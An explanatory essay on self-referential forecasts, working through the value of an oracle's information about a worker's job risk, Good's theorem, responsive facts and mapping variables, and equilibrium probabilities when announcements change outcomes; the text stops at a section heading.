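# Self-referential forecasts and the value of information about outcomes one can influence

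## What an oracle's answer is worth when it cannot change the facts

A self-referential forecast is one that can make the event it predicts more or less likely, because someone hears it and acts on it. For example, a patient who learns that she has a high risk of a heart attack may change her diet and so lower the risk. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when one does not know what will happen, has a standard way to value a forecast. It works well for weather forecasts, which do not affect the weather. It is much less clear how to value a forecast of something the recipient can influence.

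Discussions of the problem often use an oracle, an idealised forecaster who knows everything that can be known and truthfully answers any question. The listener is the person who hears the answer and can act on it. *The Value of Uncertainty Reduction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains two thought experiments of this kind. In the first, the true probability that you lose your job against your will in the next five years is either 0% or 50%, your best guess is 25%, and you are asked how much you would pay an oracle to tell you which it is. The second concerns your total income over the next ten years. Your estimate is right on average, but its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of three years' income, and you are asked how much you would pay to reduce that to a year and a half's income.

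The poster had trouble with both. Knowing the risk of losing a job seems certain to change that risk, because on hearing "50%" the poster would work overtime and look for other jobs, which ought to lower it. If the 50% already took those efforts into account, it would be much worse news than a 50% that assumed no special precautions. The income offer was confusing for a different reason. It looked like insurance rather than knowledge, since it gave less danger of a very low income in return for less hope of a very high one.

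### A worker who may be under threat

In the first version, the oracle tells a worker something he cannot change. Losing his job would make him 100 units worse off. He thinks he is equally likely to be Safe or Threatened. If he is Safe, he keeps the job whatever he does. If he is Threatened, his risk of losing it is 50%, or 20% if he puts in extra effort. The effort makes him 16 units worse off in either situation. Without it, his overall risk is 25%, as in the post.

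His expected costs (each possible cost weighted by its probability) are these:

| | If Safe | If Threatened | Not knowing which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Extra effort | 16 | 36 | 26 |

Without an oracle he carries on as usual, because his expected cost is 25 if he does and 26 if he makes the effort. Suppose an oracle will tell him which situation he is in. If the answer is "Safe", he carries on and his cost is 0. If it is "Threatened", he makes the effort, which reduces his expected cost from 50 to 36. Each answer has a chance of one half, so his expected cost before asking is 18. The oracle's answer therefore saves him 25 − 18 = 7 on average.

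That 7 is the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after hearing an answer instead of before. It is also the most the answer is worth paying for. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *value of information*, it depends on how likely the answer is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. Here the answer changes his decision half the time, and each change saves 14.

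The oracle's answer is worth more the closer the worker already was to changing his mind. At an effort cost of 10, he would work harder without any oracle, and the answer would be worth 5 because it would spare him wasted effort when he was Safe. At a cost of 40, he would not work harder even if he knew he was Threatened, so the answer would be worth nothing. The value peaks at 7.5 when the cost is 15, where both choices are equally good for someone who does not know his situation. The value also depends on his starting beliefs. At the original cost of 16, the answer would be worth 1.4 if he thought there was only a 10% chance that he was Threatened.

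Now take a colleague with the same prospects and no way to respond at all: no extra effort to make, no savings to build up, no other job to look for. His expected cost is 25 if he never asks. If he does ask, it is 0 or 50 with equal chances, and the average is again 25. The oracle's answer is worth nothing to him. The post began from the intuition that uncertainty is stressful, and he might well pay something to be rid of it, but that is a separate good and the calculation leaves it out. (It would also have to count the stress of hearing "Threatened", which happens half the time.)

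People who cannot prevent an event can often still respond to it. One commenter in the LessWrong thread applied the job question to a worker at a startup that might fail for reasons unrelated to his performance. He cannot save the company, but he can start looking for work early if he is warned. The commenter guessed that finding a comparable job would take about three months with no warning and less with plenty of it, and offered around a month's take-home pay for the oracle's answer. The offer fell to about two weeks' pay if the warning gave no way to escape the loss. These are one person's gut figures, and the commenter expected them to be higher, perhaps by a lot, for someone who would find it harder to get rehired.

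According to the same reply, the oracle does not change the listener's income. She gives him a new best estimate of it with a smaller spread, and he does not know beforehand what that estimate will be. His original spread of 3 combines the spread of 1.5 that remains after her answer with a spread of about 2.6 in where the new estimate could land, since 1.5² + 2.6² ≈ 3². So asking does not reduce his chance of a high income. He only learns sooner whether to expect a higher or lower income, and the answer is worth what he can do with that knowledge.

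To estimate the oracle's value, the replier assumed for simplicity that only two incomes were possible, one standard deviation above the original estimate and one below, with equal chances. An oracle that halves the standard deviation would then give one income a 93.3% chance and the other 6.7%. The listener keeps his plan if the answer is good, and otherwise switches to a second plan that makes the two incomes equally likely again. This raises his expected income by 0.433 of a standard deviation, or about 1.3 years' income. The replier did not believe this figure, mainly because someone who learns that their income will probably be low still doesn't know which part of their plan is to blame, and guessed that four months' income was closer. For someone who could do nothing about a low forecast except plan a pension around it, the replier guessed two months' income, and doubted that they would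 really pay even that.

### Free information never lowers expected utility

In all these cases the answer had either positive value or none. This holds generally, and the statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose the probability that a horse wins is one number relative to a little evidence and another relative to a lot, and each number is correct relative to its own evidence. Why should a gambler prefer the second? Good replied that a choice made with more evidence has an expected utility at least as high. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the chooser, and expected utility is its average, weighted by probability.

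Frank Ramsey proved much the same thing before Good, in a note written in the 1920s and published after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage included a proof in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

The proof is short. Write H₁, H₂, … for the possible states of the world, A₁, A₂, … for the acts open to the listener, and E₁, E₂, … for the answers the oracle might give, exactly one of which she will give. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ in state Hᵢ. For each act and each answer, define

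f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

This is the share of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from the cases where the answer is Eₖ. Adding the shares over all the answers gives back the act's ordinary expected utility. A listener who chooses without asking must pick one act to cover every case, so the best he can get is

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

A listener who asks first can pick a different act for each answer. By Bayes's theorem, the expected utility of Aⱼ once he has heard Eₖ is f(j, k) / P(Eₖ). He takes the act for which this is largest. To value the whole plan in advance he weights each answer by P(Eₖ), which cancels the divisor and leaves

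Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k)

The two expressions differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum, and a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The act that is best for someone who does not ask the oracle is still available after any answer, so the best act given that answer does at least as well. Averaging over the answers gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the answer.

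The worker's utility is the negative of cost. Carrying on as usual contributes 0 from the "Safe" answer and −25 from "Threatened", for a total of −25. Extra effort contributes −8 and −18, for a total of −26. Choosing the better act for each answer gives 0 − 18 = −18, which is 7 more than the best single act, the same gap as before.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants the largest total income could choose one tax regime for the whole United States, or it could choose the regime that works best in each state. The second approach cannot give a lower total, because every state does at least as well as it would have under the uniform regime.

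The proof also holds when the answer leaves some doubt. Suppose that instead of an oracle the worker has a colleague who hears rumours and is right about his situation four times in five, whichever situation it is. If she says "Threatened", he is 80% sure of it, and effort (expected cost 32) beats carrying on (40). If she says "Safe", he carries on, at an expected cost of 10. His average cost is 21, so her opinion is worth 4. If she were right only three times in five, it would be worth 1, and if she were barely better than a coin toss, he would ignore her and lose nothing. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to experiences that shift a person's probabilities without making any statement certain.

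The theorem applies only if the information is free in every respect, including time and missed opportunities. The gain is also an average, calculated before the listener asks. For example, a worker who learns that he is Threatened and spends 16 on extra effort may still lose his job, and he had an even chance of keeping it without the effort.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses the same probabilities P(Hᵢ) and the same utilities uᵢⱼ whether or not the listener asks. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms points out that this assumes finding out has no relevant effect on the state of the world. He illustrates how the assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Costello lights the match to make sure it is dry, so it is already used up when they need it.

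Ahmed and Salow's condition is that an observation may change the listener's beliefs about the events his success depends on, but not the events themselves. For an oracle, this means that her answer can affect the outcome only through the choice it informs. Without that condition, free information can do harm. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a plot summary that ruins a crime novel. The proof also assumes that the listener will revise his beliefs properly and then choose the best act, and that he knows this about himself. Skyrms mentions the compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then chooses the worst act.

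The worker's question to the oracle meets the condition. His effort changes his risk but not whether he was Safe or Threatened to begin with, so "Threatened" stays true after he hears it. The LessWrong question instead asked for the risk itself. Suppose the oracle replies "50%". If she means his risk if he carries on as usual, he can infer that he is Threatened, he makes the effort, and the reply is worth 7 to him. But the effort lowers his risk to 20%, so "50%" is wrong as a forecast of what will happen to him, and it is wrong because he heard it. If she means that the risk is 50% however hard he works, effort is pointless and the reply is worth nothing. The poster was right to be confused, because the number alone does not determine what the reply is worth.

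A self-defeating forecast makes the event it predicts less likely, as "50%" does here on the first reading. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its event more likely, as when depositors hear that a bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. In both cases, an oracle must allow for the effect of her own announcement if she wants to name an equilibrium probability, which is one that will still be correct after the listener has acted on it. It is not obvious that such a probability always exists, or that the worker should want it. He is deciding whether to work harder, and his choice is part of what she is predicting. He needs to know which question to ask her and how much to pay for the answer.

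## Facts your choice can change and facts it cannot

Decision analysts, who apply decision theory to practical choices, have their own version of the oracle. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found the field, called her the clairvoyant. She sees the past, present and future with certainty, and she sells facts. Analysts use her to price information and to check that a question is clear enough to have an answer. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, give the example of "cardiovascular status". The clairvoyant could not report it because she would not know which measurement was meant or when it should be taken. She could report the average diameter of a patient's main coronary arteries a year from now.

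In *Proximal Decision Analysis*, Howard (1971) paired clairvoyance, which reveals how an uncertain quantity will turn out, with wizardry, which lets you choose it. The oracle in the LessWrong question about income was offering clairvoyance, but the insurance that the poster thought was on offer would have required wizardry.

The job question is harder to classify because the worker has yet to decide how much effort to make. Heckerman and Shachter add in a footnote that the clairvoyant can know the future only conditional on the decisions still to be made.

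### Two arrows that make a circle

Analysts draw such problems as influence diagrams, in which arrows connect choices and uncertain events. Two kinds matter here. An arrow from a choice to an event means that the choice affects the event's outcome. An arrow from an event to a choice means that the person knows the outcome before choosing.

To value information about an event, the analyst adds an arrow from the event to the choice, calculates the expected utility of the best plan, and subtracts the expected utility of the best plan without the arrow. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* does this for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best plan is worth 77 with only a forecast and 91 with certain knowledge of the weather, so perfect information is worth 14. Taking the umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the new arrow doesn't create a cycle.

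In the worker's diagram, an arrow already runs from effort to losing the job. If the analyst adds one from losing the job back to effort, they form a circle. The worker would choose how hard to work after seeing whether he lost the job, but losing it would depend on that choice. The textbook's definition doesn't cover this case, and the textbook says only that "something more sophisticated must be done".

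Besides complicating the drawing, the circle can leave the oracle with no true yes-or-no answer to give, even if she knows everything about the worker's situation. Suppose that extra effort would save his job and nothing else would, and that he treats bad news as a warning and good news as a reason to carry on as usual. If the oracle says "you will lose your job", he makes the effort and keeps it. If she says "you will keep your job", he carries on as usual and loses it.

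### Unresponsive facts

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, define which facts an oracle can safely report. They start from Savage's picture of a decision, in which the person picks an act, the world is in some state he does not control, and the act and the state together settle what happens. Write X[S, d] for the value that X takes if the state of the world is S and the person chooses d. Then X is unresponsive to his decision if he believes that

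X[S, d₁] = X[S, d₂] for every possible state S and all acts d₁ and d₂

X is unresponsive if, in every possible state of the world, it has the same value whichever act he chooses. It is responsive if two acts would give it different values in at least one possible state.

A person has some control over a responsive event, so he cannot observe it before he chooses. Their 1994 paper had already stated this as a formal proposition and applied it to the clairvoyant, who can report an unresponsive fact before the decision but not a responsive one. The value of information about a responsive event is therefore undefined rather than zero.

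It's easy to misjudge which facts are responsive. Heckerman and Shachter use Savage's story of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be bad. The number of eggs in the finished omelette is responsive to his decision, but the number in the bowl before he decides is not, and he can check that by looking. Similarly, the worker can find out whether his name is on a list of planned redundancies today, but not whether he will still have his job in five years.

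A fact can be responsive to your choice even if its probability stays the same whatever you choose. Suppose you bet on a fair coin and the person tossing it doesn't know your bet. Your chance of winning is one half whether you choose heads or tails, but whether you win is responsive, because however the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses. If you knew how the coin would land, you could be certain of winning. Being told "You will win" doesn't help you choose a side, and whether it is true depends on the side you choose. So a fact is unresponsive only if, in every possible state, it is the same whatever you choose.

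Responsiveness also depends on which acts are available. Heckerman and Shachter treat a patient's genes as unresponsive to a doctor's recommendation, but the genes would become responsive if the doctor could offer gene therapy. Similarly, if the worker could move to a safer department as well as choose how hard to work, his status as Safe or Threatened would become responsive, and "Threatened" might stop being true after he heard it.

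The definition refers to what the person believes, so two people can disagree about which facts are responsive. The 1994 paper compares someone who thinks smoking causes lung cancer with someone who thinks a gene causes both the cancer and the enjoyment of smoking. For the second person, lung cancer is unresponsive to the decision to smoke, and the clairvoyant could report it in advance. Both people are reasoning consistently, though at most one of them is right about what causes lung cancer.

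### Asking about the pattern instead

The repair is to replace the responsive event with an unresponsive fact that contains everything the person needs to know. Heckerman and Shachter call this fact a mapping variable. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, it records whether he would get cancer if he continued and whether he would get it if he quit. There are four possible patterns:

- cancer only if he continues
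- cancer only if he quits
- cancer either way
- cancer neither way

His choice determines which half of the pattern comes true, but it doesn't change the pattern.

The worker can use the same method. He first lists what would happen to his job under each act. He then redraws the diagram so that the pattern and his choice together determine whether he loses the job, which leaves the pattern as the only uncertainty. A diagram is in canonical form when every event that the choice can change is determined by the choice and by facts that the choice cannot change. Howard developed the original version of this form so that analysts could calculate the value of information. Finally, the worker adds an arrow from the pattern to his choice. No arrow runs from his choice back to the pattern, so the diagram has no circle and he can value the answer in the ordinary way.

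To do this he needs a probability for each pattern. His risk of losing the job is 25% if he carries on and 10% if he makes the effort (half of the 20% risk when Threatened). If effort never causes him to lose a job he would otherwise have kept, he has a 75% chance of keeping it either way and a 10% chance of losing it either way. The remaining 15% is the chance that he keeps it only if he makes the effort.

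| What would happen | Chance | Best choice if he knows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the job either way | 0.75 | Carry on | 0 |
| Saved only by effort | 0.15 | Extra effort | 16 |
| Loses the job either way | 0.10 | Carry on | 100 |

If the oracle tells him which row he is in, his expected cost is 16 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.10 = 12.4. Without her answer it is 25, so the answer is worth 12.6.

Learning only whether he was Safe or Threatened was worth 7. Learning the pattern is worth 5.6 more, entirely because he avoids wasted effort. He loses his job 10% of the time in either case. With only the first answer, he makes the effort whenever he is Threatened, which is half the time. If he knows the pattern, he makes it only in the 15% of cases where it will decide whether he keeps his job.

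The most the worker should pay for any evidence about his prospects before he chooses is also 12.6. Heckerman and Shachter make this point with an imagined test of how susceptible a person's lung tissue is to cancer from tobacco smoke. The test would change the probabilities without revealing the whole pattern, so it could never be worth more than knowing the pattern itself. Finding out that he is Threatened gives the worker the same kind of partial evidence.

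The table also shows when the original yes-or-no question fails. For a worker who treats bad news as a warning, the oracle has a true answer in the first and third rows, which cover 85% of cases, but not in the second. An expected value needs an answer in every possible state, so the question has no expected value for this worker.

### A number that the risks do not supply

The assumption that effort never backfires is important because it removes the need for an extra probability judgment. Heckerman and Shachter warn that mapping variables usually require such judgments. With two acts and two outcomes, two probabilities give the risk under each act, but the four patterns require three. For the worker, the third is the chance that effort itself makes him lose the job, perhaps by drawing the attention of a manager who had forgotten about him.

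His risks of 25% and 10% are compatible with any value of that number from 0 to 10%. At 10%, he has a 65% chance of keeping the job either way, a 25% chance that only effort saves it, and a 10% chance that only effort loses it. He would never lose it both ways, so an oracle who told him the pattern could always show him how to keep it. He would need to make the effort only 25% of the time, so his expected cost would be 16 × 0.25 = 4, and her answer would be worth 21.

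So two workers with the same risk under each act could be right to pay 12.6 and 21 for the same answer. Without an oracle, the difference between the workers would not matter, because each could choose the best act from the risks alone.

The number of patterns also grows quickly. Two possible outcomes and ten possible acts give 1,024 patterns, and almost nobody could assign sensible probabilities to each one separately. Heckerman and Shachter reply that in practice people can often assume that some of the facts are independent, which reduces the number of judgments. Anyone who does this still has to defend the assumptions.

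### What the wizard is worth

A wizard who removed the risk would reduce the worker's expected cost from 25 to 0. The value of control, which is the most the worker should pay to have the uncertain fact set to whatever suits him best, is therefore 25. This is about twice the 12.6 that knowing the pattern is worth, because the clairvoyant cannot help him in the 10% of cases where he loses the job either way.

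O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, part of a handbook for managers, correctly claims that information has no value unless you are willing to change your decision, but it wrongly claims the same about control. The worker planned to carry on as usual, and he still does so after the miracle. A colleague with the same prospects but no way to respond to a warning would pay the clairvoyant nothing and the wizard 25.

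A smaller miracle can be worth less than information. Suppose the wizard only makes effort infallible, so that it always saves the job. The worker still doesn't know whether he needs the effort, so he always makes it, losing 16 each time, and the miracle is worth 9. The textbook section has a more extreme example, in which someone must decide whether to call for help about a possible fire and can check for smoke first. If he controls the smoke but cannot see whether there is a fire, his expected utility falls from −22.6 in the original problem to −23.2, because smoke he controls is no longer evidence of fire.

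In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman discuss a third measure, the value of revelation, which Howard proposed because perfect control is often hard to imagine. It is how much better off you would be if you learned that an uncertain fact has its best possible value. Like the value of clairvoyance, it is well defined only for facts that your decisions cannot change. For the worker, the best news is that he keeps the job either way. His expected cost would fall from 25 to 0, so this revelation is worth 25.

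He can't buy that revelation, because it may not be true. He can buy the oracle's answer, but it might instead leave him 9 better off than he expected (if only effort saves him) or 75 worse off (if nothing does). Weighted by their probabilities, the three changes add up to 0.75 × 25 + 0.15 × 9 − 0.10 × 75 = 12.6, which is again the value of clairvoyance.

Revelation and control happen to be equal here, but they can differ greatly. Shachter and Heckerman's example is income tax. You would be pleased to choose to pay no tax but worried to learn that you will pay none, because it probably means that you have lost your job. A wizard who could set the tax due at each level of income would offer something different from both.

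They also consider a company that sees a forecast of demand before deciding how much stock to hold. A wizard who made the forecast read "highest demand" would not raise profits, because the forecast would no longer be related to real demand. The company should be willing to pay the wizard to make the forecast more accurate, and a perfectly accurate forecast would be worth as much as clairvoyance about demand.

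All of these calculations assume that the miracle has no side effects. Shachter and Heckerman recall the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. Treating wealth as a free choice and leaving the rest of the diagram unchanged gives the wrong value for that wish, because it leaves out the son's death. Similarly, a wizard who grants a worker a job he cannot lose might also make it impossible for him to quit.

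### The half of the pattern that nobody sees

A serious limitation of the mapping variable is that it includes what would have happened under the act the person didn't choose. Heckerman and Shachter trace the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 was estimating how the yields of different crops would compare on the same plot of land when only one crop had grown there. Neyman could estimate the differences statistically, but he could not see what the other crop would have yielded on that plot.

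The worker is in the same position. Suppose he carries on as usual and loses his job. If effort never backfires, there is a 60% chance that it would have saved him (0.15 out of 0.25). Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Suppose instead that he makes the effort without consulting an oracle and keeps the job. If effort never backfires, there is only a one in six chance that it made the difference, and he will never find out whether it did. Even with records of thousands of similar workers, we could estimate the 25% and the 10% very precisely and still not know whether effort made the difference for him.

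A real adviser is hard to check when the advice affects the outcome. An adviser might tell a worker that he will lose his job however hard he works, when more effort would have saved it. The worker sees no point in trying harder, carries on as before, and loses the job. Everything he observes is consistent with the advice, even though it was false.

An oracle would not make this mistake, and the 1994 paper maintains that the clairvoyant can always see the pattern even when nobody else can. This follows from Savage's framework, in which the state of the world includes enough detail to settle the result of every act. The real world may not contain that much detail. Suppose the company chooses whom to dismiss by a truly random draw, and extra effort only improves a worker's odds. There may then be no fact about how the draw would have gone if he had worked harder. Before he chose, anyone could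 know at most his chance of losing the job under each act. Those chances depend only on whether he is Safe or Threatened, so a perfect oracle could tell him nothing more useful than which of the two he is, and her answer would be worth 7 rather than 12.6.

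## How an announced probability changes the outcome

Asking about the pattern of outcomes avoids the loop, but most people who ask about a risk want a single number. The LessWrong poster also wanted one, and said in a later comment on *The Value of Uncertainty Reduction* that they would have paid much more for the equilibrium probability than for one that became outdated once announced. Another commenter replied that the oracle would then have to choose an announcement that would still be true after people reacted to it, rather than estimate a probability, and that there may be no such announcement.

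Suppose the oracle announces that an event has probability p. The listener hears p and acts on it, and the event then has some probability g(p). The rule g is the listener's reaction function. The announced p is an equilibrium probability if

g(p) = p

For tomorrow's weather, g is flat, so only one number is correct and the forecaster can report it. If g falls as p rises, forecasts tend to be self-defeating, and if g rises, they tend to be self-fulfilling. It can be hard to guess which will happen. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises considers people whom an oracle has promised what they want. They might grow lazy and neglect the work needed to get it, or gain confidence and work twice as hard.

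### Morgenstern's regress

Economists came to this problem through business forecasting. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics could never produce reliable economic forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He saw this as a basic difference between forecasting social events and forecasting natural ones. In Mises's example, people who hear in May that a boom will last until December will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

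Correcting a forecast to allow for people's reaction to it leads to an endless series of corrections, because people will react to each corrected forecast as well.

Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on market prices (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon on election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction would come true despite changing events. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998), a retrospective by the economists Beth Allen and James Jordan, describes the kind of case Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind. If producers expect a large price rise, they invest and produce more, and the extra supply makes the actual rise smaller.

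Simon was concerned with voters who move towards the candidate leading in a poll (a bandwagon effect) or towards the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and an underdog effect lowers her share by half a point for each point by which a published figure exceeds 50%. Publishing 55% would give her 52.5%, so the poll would be wrong, but publishing 53.3% would be accurate. If a bandwagon effect instead raised her share by half a point for each of those points, the accurate figure would be 60%, but only because publishing it would add five points to her share.

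### Why a correct number exists if the reaction has no jumps

Suppose g is continuous, which means roughly that its graph has no jumps. Let d(p) = g(p) − p be the difference between the probability that results and the one the oracle announced. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so d is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Since d is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that d(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At that point g(p) = p, so the announcement is correct.

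Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the same argument with a drawing of a square. The announcement runs along the bottom, the result runs up the side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, unless you lift the pencil or leave the square.

The oracle may have to announce several numbers together, such as the prices of several goods, or the worker's chances of keeping his job, moving to another department and leaving the company. Each number can affect all the others. The intermediate value theorem covers only one number, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers any number of them. Under this theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible lists of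 probabilities form a closed, bounded and convex set, so if the resulting probabilities depend continuously on the announced ones, at least one list is correct after the oracle has announced it. The post *Fixed points and free will* applies the theorem to a list of probabilities for a person's own next actions, and notes that the result depends entirely on the assumption of continuity.

### A worker for whom no number is correct

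Consider a worker who is in fact Threatened, so his risk is 50%, or 20% with extra effort. He doesn't know these figures, only that effort removes 60% of whatever risk he faces. As before, effort costs him 16 units and losing the job would cost him 100. He takes the oracle's number at face value, as his risk if he carries on. If she announces p, he expects effort to save him 60p, so he makes the effort only if 60p is more than 16. That is when p is above 26.7%. His reaction function is therefore

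g(p) = 50% if p is at most 26.7%

g(p) = 20% if p is above 26.7%

Whatever the oracle announces, his risk will be either 50% or 20%, so only those two numbers could be correct. But if she announces 50%, he makes the effort and his risk is 20%, and if she announces 20%, he carries on as before and his risk is 50%, so neither is correct. His reaction function starts above the diagonal and ends below it, but it jumps over the diagonal at 26.7% instead of crossing it.

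One commenter in the LessWrong thread gave a more perverse example, in which the listener is determined to falsify whatever the oracle says. The worker believes the number and responds to it sensibly, but his response still makes any number the oracle could announce wrong.

The poster found it strange that a probability could be well defined until someone tried to change it, and asked how little one would have to care before it became well defined again. For this worker, the answer is that losing the job would have to cost him about 53 units or less. He would then not think effort worthwhile even at an announced 50%, so 50% would be correct. If it cost him more than about 133 units, he would make the effort even at an announced 20%, so 20% would be correct. Between these losses there is no equilibrium probability, because he would make the effort if he heard 50% but not if he heard 20%.

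### A gradual reaction, and what happens when the worker asks again

Now suppose that the worker's chance of making the effort rises steadily, from 0 when the oracle announces 20% to 1 when she announces 40%. Between those announcements the chance is 5p − 1. Effort lowers his risk by 30 percentage points, so

g(p) = 0.5 − 0.3(5p − 1) = 0.8 − 1.5p

The equilibrium probability is 32%. If 32% is announced, he has a 60% chance of making the effort, so his overall risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%.

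The same formula describes a large group of Threatened workers who all hear the same forecast and whose costs of effort are spread evenly between 12 and 24 units. If the announced risk is 32%, six in ten make the effort, and the expected share who lose their jobs is 32%. The forecast is therefore correct for the group as a whole, although each worker's own risk is 20% with the effort or 50% without it.

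For a single worker, 32% is correct only if his choice really is a matter of chance. An oracle who could see exactly which announced probabilities would make him work would again face a reaction function that jumps. A less well-informed forecaster might still draw a smooth curve for him, but it would represent her own uncertainty about how he would respond.

The oracle might try to find the 32% through Morgenstern's regress, in which she announces a number, works out how the worker will react to it, announces the resulting risk, and so on. If she starts at 50%, the next number is 20% and the one after that is 50% again, so she never gets any closer. Even if she starts at 33%, the numbers move away from 32% (30.5, 34.3, 28.6, 37.1 and so on) until they alternate between 50% and 20%.

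A gentler reaction gives a different result. Suppose the worker's chance of making the effort is 2p, for announcements up to 50%. Then g(p) = 0.5 − 0.6p, and the equilibrium probability is 31.25%, almost the same as before. This time asking again works:

| Announcement | Steep reaction, 0.8 − 1.5p | Gentle reaction, 0.5 − 0.6p |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 50% | 38% |
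| Fourth | 20% | 27.2% |
| Fifth | 50% | 33.7% |
| Sixth | 20% | 29.8% |

Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the slope of g. With a slope of −0.6, each error is 60% as large as the last and on the opposite side. With a slope of −1.5, an error grows by half each time. Near an equilibrium probability p*, repeated asking converges if the slope at p* is between −1 and 1, and moves away if the slope is steeper than that in either direction. If there is also a number k below 1 such that

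|g(p) − g(q)| ≤ k |p − q| for all announcements p and q

then there is exactly one equilibrium probability, and repeated asking reaches it from any starting point.

Machine-learning engineers meet the same condition when they retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state a theorem that retraining converges if the data are not too sensitive to the model. For a single probability, with squared error as the measure of fit, their condition reduces to the one above.

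In the steep case, the series of corrected forecasts never converges, but an oracle who announces 32% at the start is right. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem was about whether such a correct forecast exists. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck took them to mean that a forecaster could succeed if her corrected forecasts converged, because she would eventually catch up with the people reacting to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake.

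An oracle who knows g can solve g(p) = p directly. A forecaster who can only observe reactions can do better than announcing the last result. For example, she could move 40% of the way from her last announcement to the result, which in the steep case takes her from 50% to 38% and then to 32%. She could also take one announcement that proved too low and one that proved too high, and announce the number halfway between them. If g is continuous, each such test halves the range that must contain an equilibrium probability. Both methods need a listener, or a series of similar listeners, who reacts the same way each time, but a worker who hears three different forecasts in one afternoon may stop believing any of them.

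### Announcing a number at random

The worker with the sharp threshold still has no equilibrium probability. Participants in the LessWrong thread found a weaker guarantee for cases like his through a paper about time travel. A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back into its own past. Nobody knows whether any exist, but they would create a similar loop, because what comes out of the curve can affect what goes into it. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) follows the physicist David Deutsch in requiring only that the loop be consistent, and it allows the consistent state to be probabilistic.

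The worker described earlier can keep his job only by making an extra effort, which he will do only if the oracle tells him he will lose it. Hearing either answer makes it false, because he makes the effort and keeps his job if he hears "lose", and makes no effort and loses it if he hears "keep". If the oracle picks its answer by tossing a fair coin, he will hear "lose" half the time and lose his job half the time, so the frequencies match even though every answer is false.

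The same trick works with numbers. For the worker with the 26.7% threshold, the oracle can announce 50% or 20% with equal probability. Her announcements and his risk then both average 35%, but his risk is 20% whenever she says 50%, and 50% whenever she says 20%. The commenter who explained the paper's weaker guarantee called this kind of fixed point "less impressive", which seems fair, because an oracle who is right only on average doesn't help a worker who wants to know what will happen to him.

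For one worker and one probability, the halving method takes ten tests to get within a tenth of a percentage point of such a fixed point. Another comment in the thread cited the paper as evidence that no predictor could feasibly compute one. Aaronson and Watrous show that a computer with a closed timelike curve could solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Finding fixed points in general is therefore probably very hard, but the difficulty comes from processes with a vast number of possible states.

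A forecaster can randomise in better ways than by tossing a coin. Forecasters usually aim to be calibrated, which means that events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always achieve a version of this, even if the reaction function has jumps. She does not need to know that function, because she can learn what she needs by issuing forecasts and observing what happens.

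Suppose the oracle announces a number just below the worker's 26.7% threshold two times in nine, and a number just above it seven times in nine. After the lower number he carries on, and his risk of losing his job is 50%. After the higher number he makes the effort, and his risk is 20%. His overall risk is 2/9 × 50% + 7/9 × 20% = 26.7%. Rounded to the nearest whole percentage point, her forecasts are always 27%, and workers like him lose their jobs about 27% of the time.

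Anyone could expose her by using the decimal places to separate the forecasts just below the threshold from those just above it. Perdomo therefore defines a valid forecast relative to a chosen collection of tests. He also warns that a forecast can pass every test in a very broad collection and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The worker's forecast, for example, is calibrated but gives him little information, because it stays at about 27% while his actual risk switches between 50% and 20%.

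### Whether real reactions are continuous

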